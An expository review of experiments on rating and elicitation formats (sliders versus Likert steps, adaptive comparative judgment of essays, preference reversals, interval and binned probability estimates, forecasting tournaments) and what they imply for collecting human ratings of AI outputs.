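A slider lets a rater choose an answer between two steps of a rating scale. Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Slider versus Likert scales*, randomly assigned 406 people to either a 101-point slider or a five-step scale. Participants answered questions about their mood and feelings on a phone four times a day for three weeks. The two formats did not differ consistently in reliability, or significantly in how the answers related to stress. Inconsistent answers were rare in both groups, but more common with the slider (2.1 percent of occasions) than with the five-step scale (1.1 percent).

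However, the scores were not interchangeable. After the researchers converted the slider scores to a five-point range, each person's answers varied less on the slider than on the five-step scale, with average standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.87. Rounding may partly explain this. A slider position of 90 out of 100 converts to 4.6, but someone who felt the same and had only five options would probably choose 5. A developer who changes format halfway through a project should therefore have raters score some items both ways before merging the data.

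The slider's starting position also affects answers. Vollbracht and colleagues describe an earlier web experiment by Funke in which fewer people chose the midpoint when the handle started there, perhaps because leaving it in place did not feel like answering. They also report that people in web surveys took longer and skipped more questions with sliders than with steps.

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for speed. They paid crowd workers to judge how positive 100 Amazon reviews were, using seven labelled steps, a slider or a blank line to click on. Ten workers judged each review in each format, and the slider was the quickest. Agreement between individual workers, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.74 for both the steps and the slider and 0.64 for the blank line. The averages of ten judgments correlated with the reviewers' own star ratings almost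 equally in all three formats (0.88). Asking separately about positive and negative feelings took longer and mostly lowered agreement.

Han and colleagues recommend the slider, partly because single slider answers came closest to a ranking they had built by best-worst scaling, in which a worker sees four items and picks the best and the worst. On the measures of agreement and accuracy above, though, the slider only tied with the seven-step scale.

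The team then had workers use the slider to rate replies in conversations, most of them written by AI systems. Workers' ratings of the same reply correlated at only about 0.3. Averaging four workers' ratings gives a reliability above 0.9 if agreement is 0.74, but reaching 0.9 takes 21 workers if agreement is 0.3. The two agreement figures are different statistics, but changing the material clearly affected agreement far more than replacing steps with a slider.

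### Comparative judgment of school essays

In comparative judgment, judges make many choices between pairs instead of scoring each item. The method began with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who used his 1927 model to assign numerical values to qualities that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. In schools, teachers see two essays on a screen and pick the better one, usually without a marking scheme. Software then fits a model such as Bradley-Terry to the choices and gives each essay a score.

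Pollitt (2012), in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, reported a reliability of 0.96 for essays by children aged 9 to 11, higher than ordinary marking usually achieves. The coefficient comes from the fitted scores:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, reliability is 0.90. Pollitt's software was adaptive, meaning it paired essays whose scores so far were close. This should save teachers' time because choices between close items are the most informative.

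Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, argued that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient. Suppose four essays are equally good and judges choose at random. A beats B, and C beats D. The software then pairs the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. A and D are never compared, so D has no chance to beat A and show that the gap between them is smaller than it seems. Lucky early wins spread the scores apart, and the formula counts this spread as real differences in quality. In Bramley's simulations, even random choices could produce a high coefficient.

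Pollitt replied in 2015 that these simulations did not reproduce the adaptive procedure properly, and that a valid simulation gave a much smaller bias. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, found separate support for the coefficient itself. They split the judges in 26 assessments into halves and found that the coefficient was a good guide to the correlation between the halves' rankings. For an adaptive assessment, the safest check is to have two groups of judges work separately, each with its own pairings, and compare their results, because Bramley's mechanism cannot make two independent groups agree.

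High reliability also takes many judgments. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Verhavert and colleagues found that each essay needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison covers two essays, so 100 essays need 1,300 to 1,850 choices to reach 0.90. Preference datasets for language models mostly have one choice per pair and no comparisons between responses to different prompts, so reliability figures from school assessments in which every essay is compared with dozens of others don't apply to them.

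### Choices and prices that contradict each other

So far the formats have differed mainly in how noisy they are. Other experiments show that a format can change which item people prefer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
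- a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 73 percent of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher was much rarer. Careless answers would produce contradictions in both directions, so random label noise is a poor explanation. The usual explanation is that people who must answer in dollars start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the result in 1979 by adding real payments and other controls, but the contradictions persisted.

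In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found another cause. They described two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, while Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. X would save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life.

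Programme X would save 70 more lives than the alternative, but it would cost $55 million instead of $12 million. When participants chose between the two, 67 percent picked X, which implies that they valued a life at more than $614,000. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Someone who put the cost of X at $40 million was willing to pay an extra $28 million for 70 lives, or $400,000 per life, and should therefore reject X at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4 percent of the answers favoured X.

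Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, since that is easy to justify. When they produce a number, they trade the attributes off more evenly. If raters regard factual accuracy as the most important quality of an AI answer, pairwise choices may give it more weight than scores do, and a reward model would learn that weight as if it were the raters' fixed opinion. The experiments show a format bias that collecting more answers in either format would not remove. They don't show how large the shift would be for AI answers. They also don't show which format is right, because there is no independent record of what a life is worth to the participants.

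### One item at a time or two together

Showing two items together can reverse a preference even when the response format stays the same. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Each person saw both | $19 | $27 |

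Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, while few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number had little effect on people who saw only one dictionary. People who saw both could easily judge the number of entries, and they gave it more weight than the cover.

Some flaws in an AI answer are hard to notice without a comparison. A rater can see that a single answer is badly laid out, but may not notice that it omits an important drug interaction until another answer mentions it. Switching from ratings to pairwise choices usually changes both the response format and what the rater sees, so a difference in results could come from either. To separate the two effects, a developer can have raters score two answers side by side, as some evaluators of machine translation do.

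Viewing items together is not always more valid than viewing them separately. Hsee and Zhang argued in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that people comparing options overestimate how much a small difference will matter once they have only one of them. Chatbot users normally read only one answer, so a pairwise choice decided by a difference in tone they would never notice overstates the importance of that difference. But an answer that omits a drug interaction can harm a user who doesn't notice the omission, so side-by-side comparison is the better guide in that case.

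### Ranges drawn as ellipses

Most people have often answered on a five-point scale but have rarely given a range. In *Capturing richer information*, Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021) tested whether people could use an interval response after brief instructions. Forty participants, mostly from the University of Nottingham, answered 63 questions by drawing an ellipse along a line on a touchscreen, with its ends marking the lower and upper bounds. They were told to draw a wider ellipse for more uncertainty, range or vagueness, but not what probability the interval should cover.

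The participants first accurately copied ranges from a chart of pets' life expectancies. They then saw sets of marbles, each with five rows of seven, and estimated how many marbles in each row were blue. They drew one ellipse for the whole set, first with six marbles hidden in each row, then with three, then with none. A range could therefore express either real differences between rows in the number of blue marbles or uncertainty about the hidden marbles.

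In a statistical model, the width of people's ranges grew almost one for one with visible differences between rows (a coefficient of 0.99), but by only 0.78 for each unit of hidden information. When all marbles are visible and the rows run from two blue marbles to five, the model correctly gives a width of about 3. When six marbles are hidden in each row and there are no visible differences, the possible range is 6 wide, but the model gives about 4.7. When hidden marbles and visible differences occurred together, the ranges fell further below the sum of the two. Ellerby and colleagues conclude that people report real spread well but understate their ignorance, in line with the overprecision that other researchers find in 90 percent intervals.

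The conclusion about ignorance is weaker than it looks, because it relies on comparing participants' ranges with the widest range possible. The midpoints of the ellipses suggest that participants gave each hidden marble an even chance of being blue. On that assumption, a row's six hidden marbles include between one and five blue ones 97 percent of the time, and all five rows stay within those limits 85 percent of the time. A range 4 wide would therefore be reasonable for someone aiming at 85 percent coverage. Participants were not told what coverage to aim for, so a width of 4.7 does not prove that they were overconfident.

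Other questions tested whether people could express confusion. Participants rated how well various words described them, and their ranges were narrowest for common words such as "talkative", wider for rare ones such as "garrulous" and widest for invented ones such as "brendacious". Most people circled the entire scale for an invented word. Some, probably out of habit from ordinary scales, marked only the centre, which wrongly suggests a definite neutral opinion.

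Ranges were less useful when people did not notice that a question was ambiguous. When participants were asked what a 10 percent recycling rate would become if it increased "by 50%", some answered 15 percent and others 60 percent. Only a minority drew a range that covered both. A rater who misreads the instructions for judging AI outputs can also give a narrow range around an answer to the wrong question. This problem would show up in disagreement between raters rather than in the width of any one rater's range.

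Participants rated the range format an average of 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.5 for overall liking. The whole session took 30 to 40 minutes. Ellerby and colleagues had no group giving single-point answers, so their experiment doesn't show how much extra time a range takes. It also doesn't show whether people would like the format as much after hundreds of items.

### What the width of a range measures

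A developer who wants to give less weight to uncertain judgments needs an interval's width to reflect doubt about the particular item. Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024), in *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses*, tested a slider with two handles on 224 people. Participants rated how well adjectives described them over the past year, and a wide range meant that the answer depended on the situation. They completed the ratings twice, six to eight weeks apart, using an ordinary slider for half of the adjectives.

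A range still provides a usable single score, its midpoint, which worked as well as an answer on an ordinary slider. The midpoint's retest reliability was 0.92 for extraversion and 0.87 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for the slider, and the two formats' scores correlated at 0.88 or more.

The widths of the ranges were also fairly stable, with retest reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.73. But people who gave wide ranges for extraversion also gave wide ranges for conscientiousness, with a correlation of at least 0.94. The positions of the ranges correlated at only about 0.3 between the two traits. Kloft and colleagues think the more plausible explanation is that many people have a preferred width and use it for every adjective, in which case the high reliability partly measures a habit. Some people may instead be more changeable in everything they do.

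Kloft and Heck (2024), in *Discriminant validity of interval response formats*, got more encouraging results in a follow-up with more varied questions. They collected ranges for 92 items in seven kinds of task, including personality ratings, estimates and judgments about the meaning of words. Widths grouped by kind of task, and people showed no strong general tendency to give wide or narrow ranges, so they evidently adapt their widths to the task. They may still have a habitual width within each kind of task, which could affect their ranges when they rate hundreds of AI answers for helpfulness, since that is a single kind of task.

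Comparing widths between raters is therefore risky. If one rater's ranges are usually 10 points wide and another's are usually 40, a range of 30 signals unusual doubt in the first rater but unusual confidence in the second. Weighting every judgment by the inverse of its squared width would make the first rater's typical answer count 16 times as much as the second's, even if both were equally accurate. Dividing each width by the rater's own average, like normalising scores, also removes real differences between raters, in this case differences in knowledge. To tell habit from knowledge, a developer can include items with known answers and check whether the raters who give narrow ranges are closer to the truth.

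## Laboratory experiments on intervals and probability distributions

In most experiments, the ranges that people are 90 percent sure of contain the true value far less than nine times in ten. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the usual share, called the hit rate, between 30 and 60 percent. Researchers cannot detect this fault, called overprecision, from ranges on attitude scales, because nobody can look up how talkative a person really is. To study it, they instead ask about populations, temperatures or election dates, and tell people how sure they should be of their ranges.

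### Producing a range and judging one

In two experiments published in 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that this overconfidence almost disappears when people are given a range and judge the probability that it contains the true value. The ranges were the same ones that had shown strong overconfidence when people produced them.

The same team made such a comparison in an earlier experiment, reported in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003). Twenty students each gave 120 ranges for the populations of countries. Each range was to be the smallest that the student was 50, 75 or 100 percent certain contained the true figure. Another 20 students read these ranges as statements ("The population of Burma lies between X and Y millions") and gave the probability that each was correct.

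The requested probabilities averaged 75 percent. The published test statistics imply that the second group gave the same ranges an average probability of roughly 59 percent, and that about 49 percent of the ranges contained the true figure. Producing ranges therefore led to about 26 points of overconfidence, and judging them led to about 10. When the second group then produced ranges for the same countries, it became about as overconfident as the first, so the difference evidently came from the format and not from how well each group knew its own limits.

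A developer can phrase many questions about AI outputs to get either an interval or a probability. For example, they can ask for a 90 percent range for the number of factual errors in a long answer, or ask how likely it is that the answer contains more than three.

### Why remembered cases give narrow ranges

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference with a theory they call naive sampling. A student who doesn't know Burma's population recalls a few Asian countries whose populations they do know, and assumes those few are representative of all Asian countries. The response format determines how the student uses this sample.

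To produce a range that is certain to contain the answer, the student goes from the lowest remembered value to the highest. With four remembered countries, Burma makes a fifth, and it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among them. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so the range contains it with probability 3/5, or 60 percent. For n remembered cases,

P(range contains the next value) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

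The formula predicts that "100 percent" ranges built from three cases will contain 50 percent of the true values. The share rises to 75 percent with seven cases and 90 percent with 19. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with the real populations of 188 countries, the ranges built from three cases contained about half of the true values, as predicted.

A small sample is usually less spread out than the group it comes from, and its centre is usually off. If people base a range on four remembered cases and mean it to hold the middle half of a bell-shaped quantity, it will contain the true value 39 percent of the time, rather than 50, when only the spread is wrong, and 34 percent when the centre is wrong too. Averaging the ranges of many people would correct the centre but not the width. If their memories were independent, averaging would raise the hit rate of a "certain" range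 from 60 percent to about 70 percent, and adding more people would not raise it further.

A student who judges a given range only has to count remembered examples. If one of four remembered countries has a population between 25 and 60 million, the student answers 25 percent. This estimate is crude, but proportions in small samples are right on average. The student needs to recall different countries from those that produced the range, because otherwise all four lie inside it and the range looks certain to be right. Hansson and colleagues think that overlapping memories explain the 10 points of overconfidence that remained. If so, raters should be better at judging other people's ranges than their own.

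The theory predicts that 50 percent ranges will also be too narrow. But *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that Budescu and Du (2007) found people's 90 percent ranges too narrow, their 70 percent ranges about right and their 50 percent ranges too wide. Small samples can't produce ranges that are too wide on average, so something else must also affect the widths.

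### Four changes to the question

Soll and Klayman (2004) replaced the request for an 80 percent range with two questions. They asked people for a number that the true value had a 90 percent chance of exceeding, and then for one that it had a 90 percent chance of falling below. The two answers define the same 80 percent range, but the hit rate rose from 39 to 57 percent. They attribute the increase to people searching their memory twice, once for each question. Splitting the question does not always help, however. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), 103 people predicted the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead, and the hit rate for 90 percent ranges was 74 percent with either method.

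Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) let people state the probability themselves. Their four-step procedure asks for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best estimate, and finally the chance that the range contains the truth. Analysts then convert every range to a common probability. With lower bound L, upper bound U, best estimate B, stated confidence C and target S, the new bounds are

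B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

The procedure converts a best estimate of 40, a range from 20 to 70 and a confidence of 60 percent into an 80 percent range from about 13 to 80. Mandel and colleagues used a version of it with 550 members of the public, on questions whose answers were percentages. The converted 80 percent ranges contained the correct answer only 62 to 67 percent of the time. The conversion formula explains little of this shortfall. A typical range was 42 points wide, with a stated confidence of 74 percent. The formula widens that range to 45 points, and assuming a bell curve would widen it to 48.

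Winman and colleagues developed an adaptive method that produces a range by asking people to judge ranges, which is easier than producing them. People see a range and estimate the probability that it contains the true value. If their estimate is above the target probability, the next range is narrower, and if it is below, the next is wider. This continues until their estimate matches the target. Haran and colleagues report that the resulting ranges were less overprecise than those people produced directly, but that people gave narrow ranges again when they returned to the ordinary format.

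Haran and colleagues' remedy is to ask for a probability distribution. Their method, subjective probability interval estimates (SPIES), divides all the possible values into bins, and the person gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100 percent. To find a 90 percent range, software starts with the likeliest bin and adds neighbouring bins until they total 90 percent, taking only the fraction of the last bin that it needs. For example, if a rater puts 5 percent on a score of 4, 20 percent on 5, 50 percent on 6 and 25 percent on 7, the range includes all of 6 and 7 and three quarters of 5.

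| Changed format and question | Target | Hit rate, one plain range | Hit rate, changed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bounds, Soll and Klayman | 80% | 39% | 57% |
| Two bounds, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| Four steps, percentages | 80% | not tested | 62–67% |
| Bins, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | 88% |
| Bins, Washington temperature | 90% | 29% | 74% |
| Bins, election years of US presidents | 90% | 54% | 77% |

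Bins produced the largest gains, but their layout also affected the answers. In the Washington experiment, people who saw 10 main bins assigned some probability to 4.2 of them on average, while people who saw 20 used 6.4. The 20 bins were half as wide, so the same beliefs should have filled about twice as many. The finer bins therefore led to narrower ranges. A developer who divides a rating scale into more steps may likewise record more certainty from the same raters.

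Stretching every range by a fixed factor would take much less work than changing the question. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks some psychological corrections might help a lot but expects no mathematical one to work consistently. One possible reason is that, under naive sampling, the right factor would depend on how many relevant cases each person can remember about each topic.

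### Wider ranges without lower confidence

The higher hit rates with bins could come partly from how people fill in the form. Someone who considers a bin impossible may still feel obliged to give it a few percent, which widens the range without changing what the person believes. To avoid this problem, the ten preregistered experiments in Hu and Simmons's *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* measured everyone's confidence with the same final question.

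In one experiment, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in a probability distribution, others gave a 90 percent range, and the rest did neither. Everyone then gave the probability that their prediction was within 5 points of the actual score. The average answer was 60.5 percent, but only 37.7 percent of the predictions were that close. Filling in a distribution raised the stated probability by about 4 percentage points compared with doing neither. In two later experiments on basketball, the increase was about 5 percentage points. When people only ticked the bins that seemed possible, without giving probabilities, their confidence did not rise significantly. Hu and Simmons think that people put most of the probability near their first guess and then take the resulting distribution as confirmation of that guess.

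They also found signs of form-filling. In both basketball experiments, more than 60 percent of the people who first ticked the possible bins later gave some probability to bins they had left unticked. But form-filling can't explain all of the extra width. If people just spread probability over whatever bins they saw, a longer scale would produce wider ranges. When Haran and colleagues doubled the length of their temperature scale and kept the bins at 10 degrees, the average width only rose from 33.4 to 33.5 degrees.

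The higher hit rate is still an advantage for a developer who uses only the recorded distributions. The widths of those distributions are less useful for measuring each rater's doubt. Among the football fans, the width of the range implied by a distribution correlated at only −0.11 with willingness to bet on the prediction, compared with 0.28 for a plain statement of probability.

### Effects on the best estimate

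Ranges can contain the truth more often because they are wider or because their midpoints are closer to it. The ranges from bins did so because they were wider. For the US presidents, they averaged 36 years, compared with 18 years for plain ranges. Their midpoints were not significantly closer to the truth in any of Haran and colleagues' three experiments.

Supporters of the four-step procedure say it should also improve the best estimate, because thinking about the extremes first brings more evidence to mind. Mandel and colleagues tested this by asking some people for the best estimate before the bounds and others for the bounds first. They ran three experiments with three kinds of question, and the order made a significant difference in only one of the nine comparisons. The order did not significantly affect the width or calibration of the ranges. They conclude that the claimed benefit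 deserves scepticism.

Their averages are a little more favourable than that. In all nine comparisons, people who gave the bounds first had the smaller average error. Roughly pooling the three experiments, assuming groups of equal size, gives an improvement of about 1.7 points on an average error of about 22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). This estimate could be biased, because the researchers excluded more than a third of the otherwise eligible participants for missing or contradictory answers, and the question order may have affected who was excluded. Still, the data fit a small benefit better than no benefit. A developer who already asks for bounds and a best estimate loses nothing by asking for the bounds first.

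### Feedback, practice and expertise

People new to giving ranges can improve if they learn how their earlier ranges turned out. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), forecasters were overconfident at first and became significantly better calibrated after feedback. They improved mainly by learning to judge the noise in the series they were forecasting, and did not resort to extremely wide ranges. That knowledge may not help with a different kind of question.

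McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Tomassini and others in which professional auditors did unusually well. Their 98 percent ranges for account balances contained the true balance 93 percent of the time. The auditors had received detailed training in probability distributions and could revise their answers. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of experience.

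Practice with bins is a less certain way to improve later ranges. In the experiment on US presidents, people who had already used bins gave plain ranges averaging 20.8 years, compared with 15.6 years for people who had not. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this effect in a further study. In his dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran found that practice helped only under particular conditions. In one experiment, people saw a set of values before estimating, and using bins improved their later ranges only if they had seen the values for a moderate time, not a very short or very long one.

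Knowing more about the subject raises the hit rate only a little. McKenzie and colleagues gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group were experts on one topic and novices on the other. For questions about percentages, the hit rate of 90 percent ranges was 44 percent for experts and 41 percent for novices. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which by itself would have raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower. For questions about quantities, such as a company's revenue, the hit rate was 43 percent for experts and 36 percent for novices.

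Other students, who were shown the percentage questions and asked to predict the results, put the experts' hit rate at 75 percent, which was far too high. Their prediction for novices, 48 percent, was much closer to the actual rate. This evidence suggests that a lawyer or doctor hired to judge AI outputs would give narrower ranges than a layperson, centred closer to the true values. But a developer who expects 90 percent of those ranges to contain the true value would be about as badly misled as with a layperson's ranges.

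### Narrow ranges as a choice

The pattern in the experts' answers fits a different explanation, that people give narrow ranges because narrow ranges are useful. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that researchers should judge estimates by what they communicate as well as by their calibration. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second range contains the price, but many people would probably still prefer the first. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, argue that it is usually sensible to trade accuracy for informativeness. For example, a dinner guest who says they will arrive "between 5 and 8" is more likely to be right than one who says "5:30ish", but the second answer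 is more helpful.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that the width of people's ranges hardly changed with the level of confidence the instructions asked for. This is some evidence that people have a habitual width that suits conversation. Such a habit would also explain why Budescu and Du found 90 percent ranges too narrow and 50 percent ranges too wide. But the students in Hansson and colleagues' experiment did widen their ranges as the requested probability rose. Each student answered at all three levels, which probably made the difference between the levels hard to ignore.

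A reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's post objects that researchers explicitly ask for 90 percent, whatever people do at dinner. The request already settles how much width is worth. A standard way to score 90 percent ranges makes this precise:

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the range misses the truth)

Lower scores are better, and a person gets the best expected score by leaving a 5 percent chance that the truth falls below the range and a 5 percent chance that it falls above. For the house that sells for $525,000, the narrow range scores $40,000 + 20 × $5,000 = $140,000 and the wide range scores $600,000. Preferring the narrow range after a near miss is therefore consistent with wanting 90 percent ranges, but missing more than half the time is not. If the truth lies above the upper bound 28 percent of the time, raising that bound by $1 adds $1 of width and reduces the average penalty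 by about 20 × 0.28 = $5.60.

This calculation shows that the ranges are too narrow for the stated task, but people might still be narrowing them deliberately to be more informative. The experiments in which nobody chooses a width are better evidence against that. Hu and Simmons fixed the margin at 5 points, so the football fans could not make their answers more informative by exaggerating, yet they still overstated their chances by 23 percentage points. The results of the four-step procedure are also hard to reconcile with a deliberate trade-off. People could give a narrow, useful range and admit that it might well be wrong, yet the converted ranges still fell 13 to 18 percentage points short of their target.

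A preference for narrow, informative ranges may explain part of the shortfall. In Hansson and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 26 points disappeared when other students only had to state a probability for the same ranges. That preference could explain up to 16 points, but naive sampling explains them too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The preference doesn't account for the other 10 points, which remained.

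### Judgments without a known answer

A developer can check some judgments of AI outputs against the truth, such as how many citations in an answer are invented or what share of a model's programs fail their tests. The laboratory results should apply best to these judgments, though none of the experiments used them.

Widening a range improves it only if it was too narrow, and showing that requires a true value to compare it with. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a field study of risks to bays in New Zealand, compared experts' estimates before and after a group workshop. The experts were more uncertain afterwards, and the study treats this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence, but it had no known answers to check the estimates against.

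Ranges are also too narrow when people predict what others think or do. Mandel and colleagues included some questions of this kind, mostly about behaviour rather than taste, such as what percentage of survey respondents had petted a cat in the last three days. The converted 80 percent ranges for these questions contained the true percentage 59 to 72 percent of the time. Hu and Simmons asked about preferences, such as what share of respondents preferred pizza to pasta, and people were again overconfident. Raters who predict the average helpfulness score that a large panel would give an AI answer are therefore likely to give ranges that are too narrow.

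When raters give a range for their own opinion of an answer, the developer can have them score the answer again some weeks later and check whether the new score falls within the range. This tests how well raters know their own reliability, but not whether their judgments are valid.

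## Forecasting tournaments: formats tested against real outcomes

Forecasts of public events eventually turn out right or wrong, so researchers can score a response format for accuracy as well as for agreement between people. Laboratory quizzes also have known answers, but tournaments show how people use a format over months, on questions whose answers nobody can yet look up. Much of the evidence comes from a programme started in 2010 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

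### One estimate or three in a prediction market

In a prediction market, participants move a shared estimate of an event's probability. DAGGRE, a market in the IARPA programme, let people enter a probability directly. Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring*, randomly assigned DAGGRE users to two versions. In the ordinary version, 1,276 people could see the market's history and change its estimate immediately. The other 1,275 first had to give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate.

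| Forecast | Mean Brier score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Best of the three estimates, before seeing the market | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) |
| Ordinary group's market forecast closest in time | 0.69 (0.55 to 0.83) |
| First market forecast, three-estimate group | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) |
| First market forecast, ordinary group | 0.71 (0.60 to 0.82) |

None of the differences was significant. The three-estimate format had a better (lower) score, 0.60, but the confidence intervals are compatible with anything from an improvement of about 0.30 to a worsening of about 0.08. That score also comes from a self-selected group. Only 80 of the 412 people who gave three estimates went on to change the market, compared with 145 people in the ordinary group, and those 80 may have been keener or better informed.

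Olson and colleagues also combined each group's most recent forecasts every morning and scored the result. The groups again did not differ significantly. After seeing the market's history, people in the three-estimate group moved towards the market's figure and then forecast much like people in the other groups.

All four averages are poor. Someone who always answers 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.25, or 0.50 on the version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about skilled forecasters. It also tested only whether giving bounds improves the best estimate. The bounds themselves couldn't be checked against a true probability, because an event either happens or doesn't.

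### Rounding probabilities to coarse categories

Many organisations prefer words such as "likely" to numbers because they doubt that people can judge probabilities finely. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions for the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's tournament. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and measured how much the Brier score rose. Seven bins match the number of phrases in official guidelines for US intelligence analysts, and three match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence.

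| Forecasters | Mean Brier score | Average increase, 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of participants each year. Their percentage increases are large partly because their scores were small to begin with, and a few questions raise the averages. The median increases were 10, 55 and 142 percent.

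Rounding does the most harm to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.020. Rounding to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, about 7 percent, raises the expected score to 0.022. With three bins the forecast becomes 17 percent and the score 0.041, and with two bins it becomes 25 percent and the score 0.073. The expected score for a 40 percent forecast rises less, from 0.240 to 0.242 with seven bins, 0.250 with three and 0.263 with two. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts to seven bins, accuracy fell in every part of the scale, but Brier scores rose by an average of 86 percent for the most extreme forecasts and 2 percent for those near the middle.

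For ordinary participants, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven bins slightly improved the median score, presumably because it corrected some overconfidence. A developer who asks untrained raters for the probability that an answer is correct would therefore lose little accuracy by offering only seven options, but would lose more with excellent raters.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for each person's threshold, the number of bins at which rounding stopped making their forecasts significantly worse. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. The regression implies a threshold of about three for a man of average accuracy and activity with no training or team. Training and teamwork were each associated with a higher threshold, but education and numeracy made no significant difference. Three probably underestimates how many levels of probability such a person can distinguish, because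 small losses are hard to detect in one person's forecasts. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, but Friedman and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from experience and how much from the larger sample.

Nobody in this study answered in words or on a coarse scale. Friedman and colleagues defend rounding because a forecaster who writes "high confidence" might mean 70 or 90 percent, which makes the answer impossible to score. That is a good reason not to test words, but a scale with seven numbered steps doesn't have this problem, and a tournament could assign it at random. Rounding also doesn't capture the mistakes readers make when they interpret a forecast. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military chiefs put the chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote to President Kennedy of "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds.

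### Curves and bins for whole distributions

Forecasting websites collect a full probability distribution for quantities such as next month's deaths from a disease. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) used two sites with different interfaces to forecast COVID-19 in the United States.

On Metaculus, the forecaster starts with a bell-shaped curve (a logistic distribution). A square on a slider marks the median, with a circle on each side. 25 percent of the probability lies below the lower circle and 25 percent above the upper one. Moving the square shifts the curve, and moving the circles stretches it. A forecaster who expects either a quick decline or a new wave can add up to four more curves and give each a weight.

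Good Judgment Open uses bins, as Haran and colleagues' method does. The forecaster sets each bin's probability with a slider or a text box, and the site accepts the forecast only when the running total reaches one.

Each interface adds something the forecaster did not say. With a single symmetrical logistic curve, the 90 percent range is always about 2.7 times as wide as the 50 percent range. Someone who sets the median at 100 and the circles marking the 50 percent range at 90 and 110 has therefore also given a 90 percent range of about 73 to 127, perhaps without considering it. Bins leave the extremes to the forecaster, but they don't show how the probability is spread within a bin. If the top bin is "20,000 or more", a 30 percent forecast there is consistent with expecting either a mild increase or a disaster.

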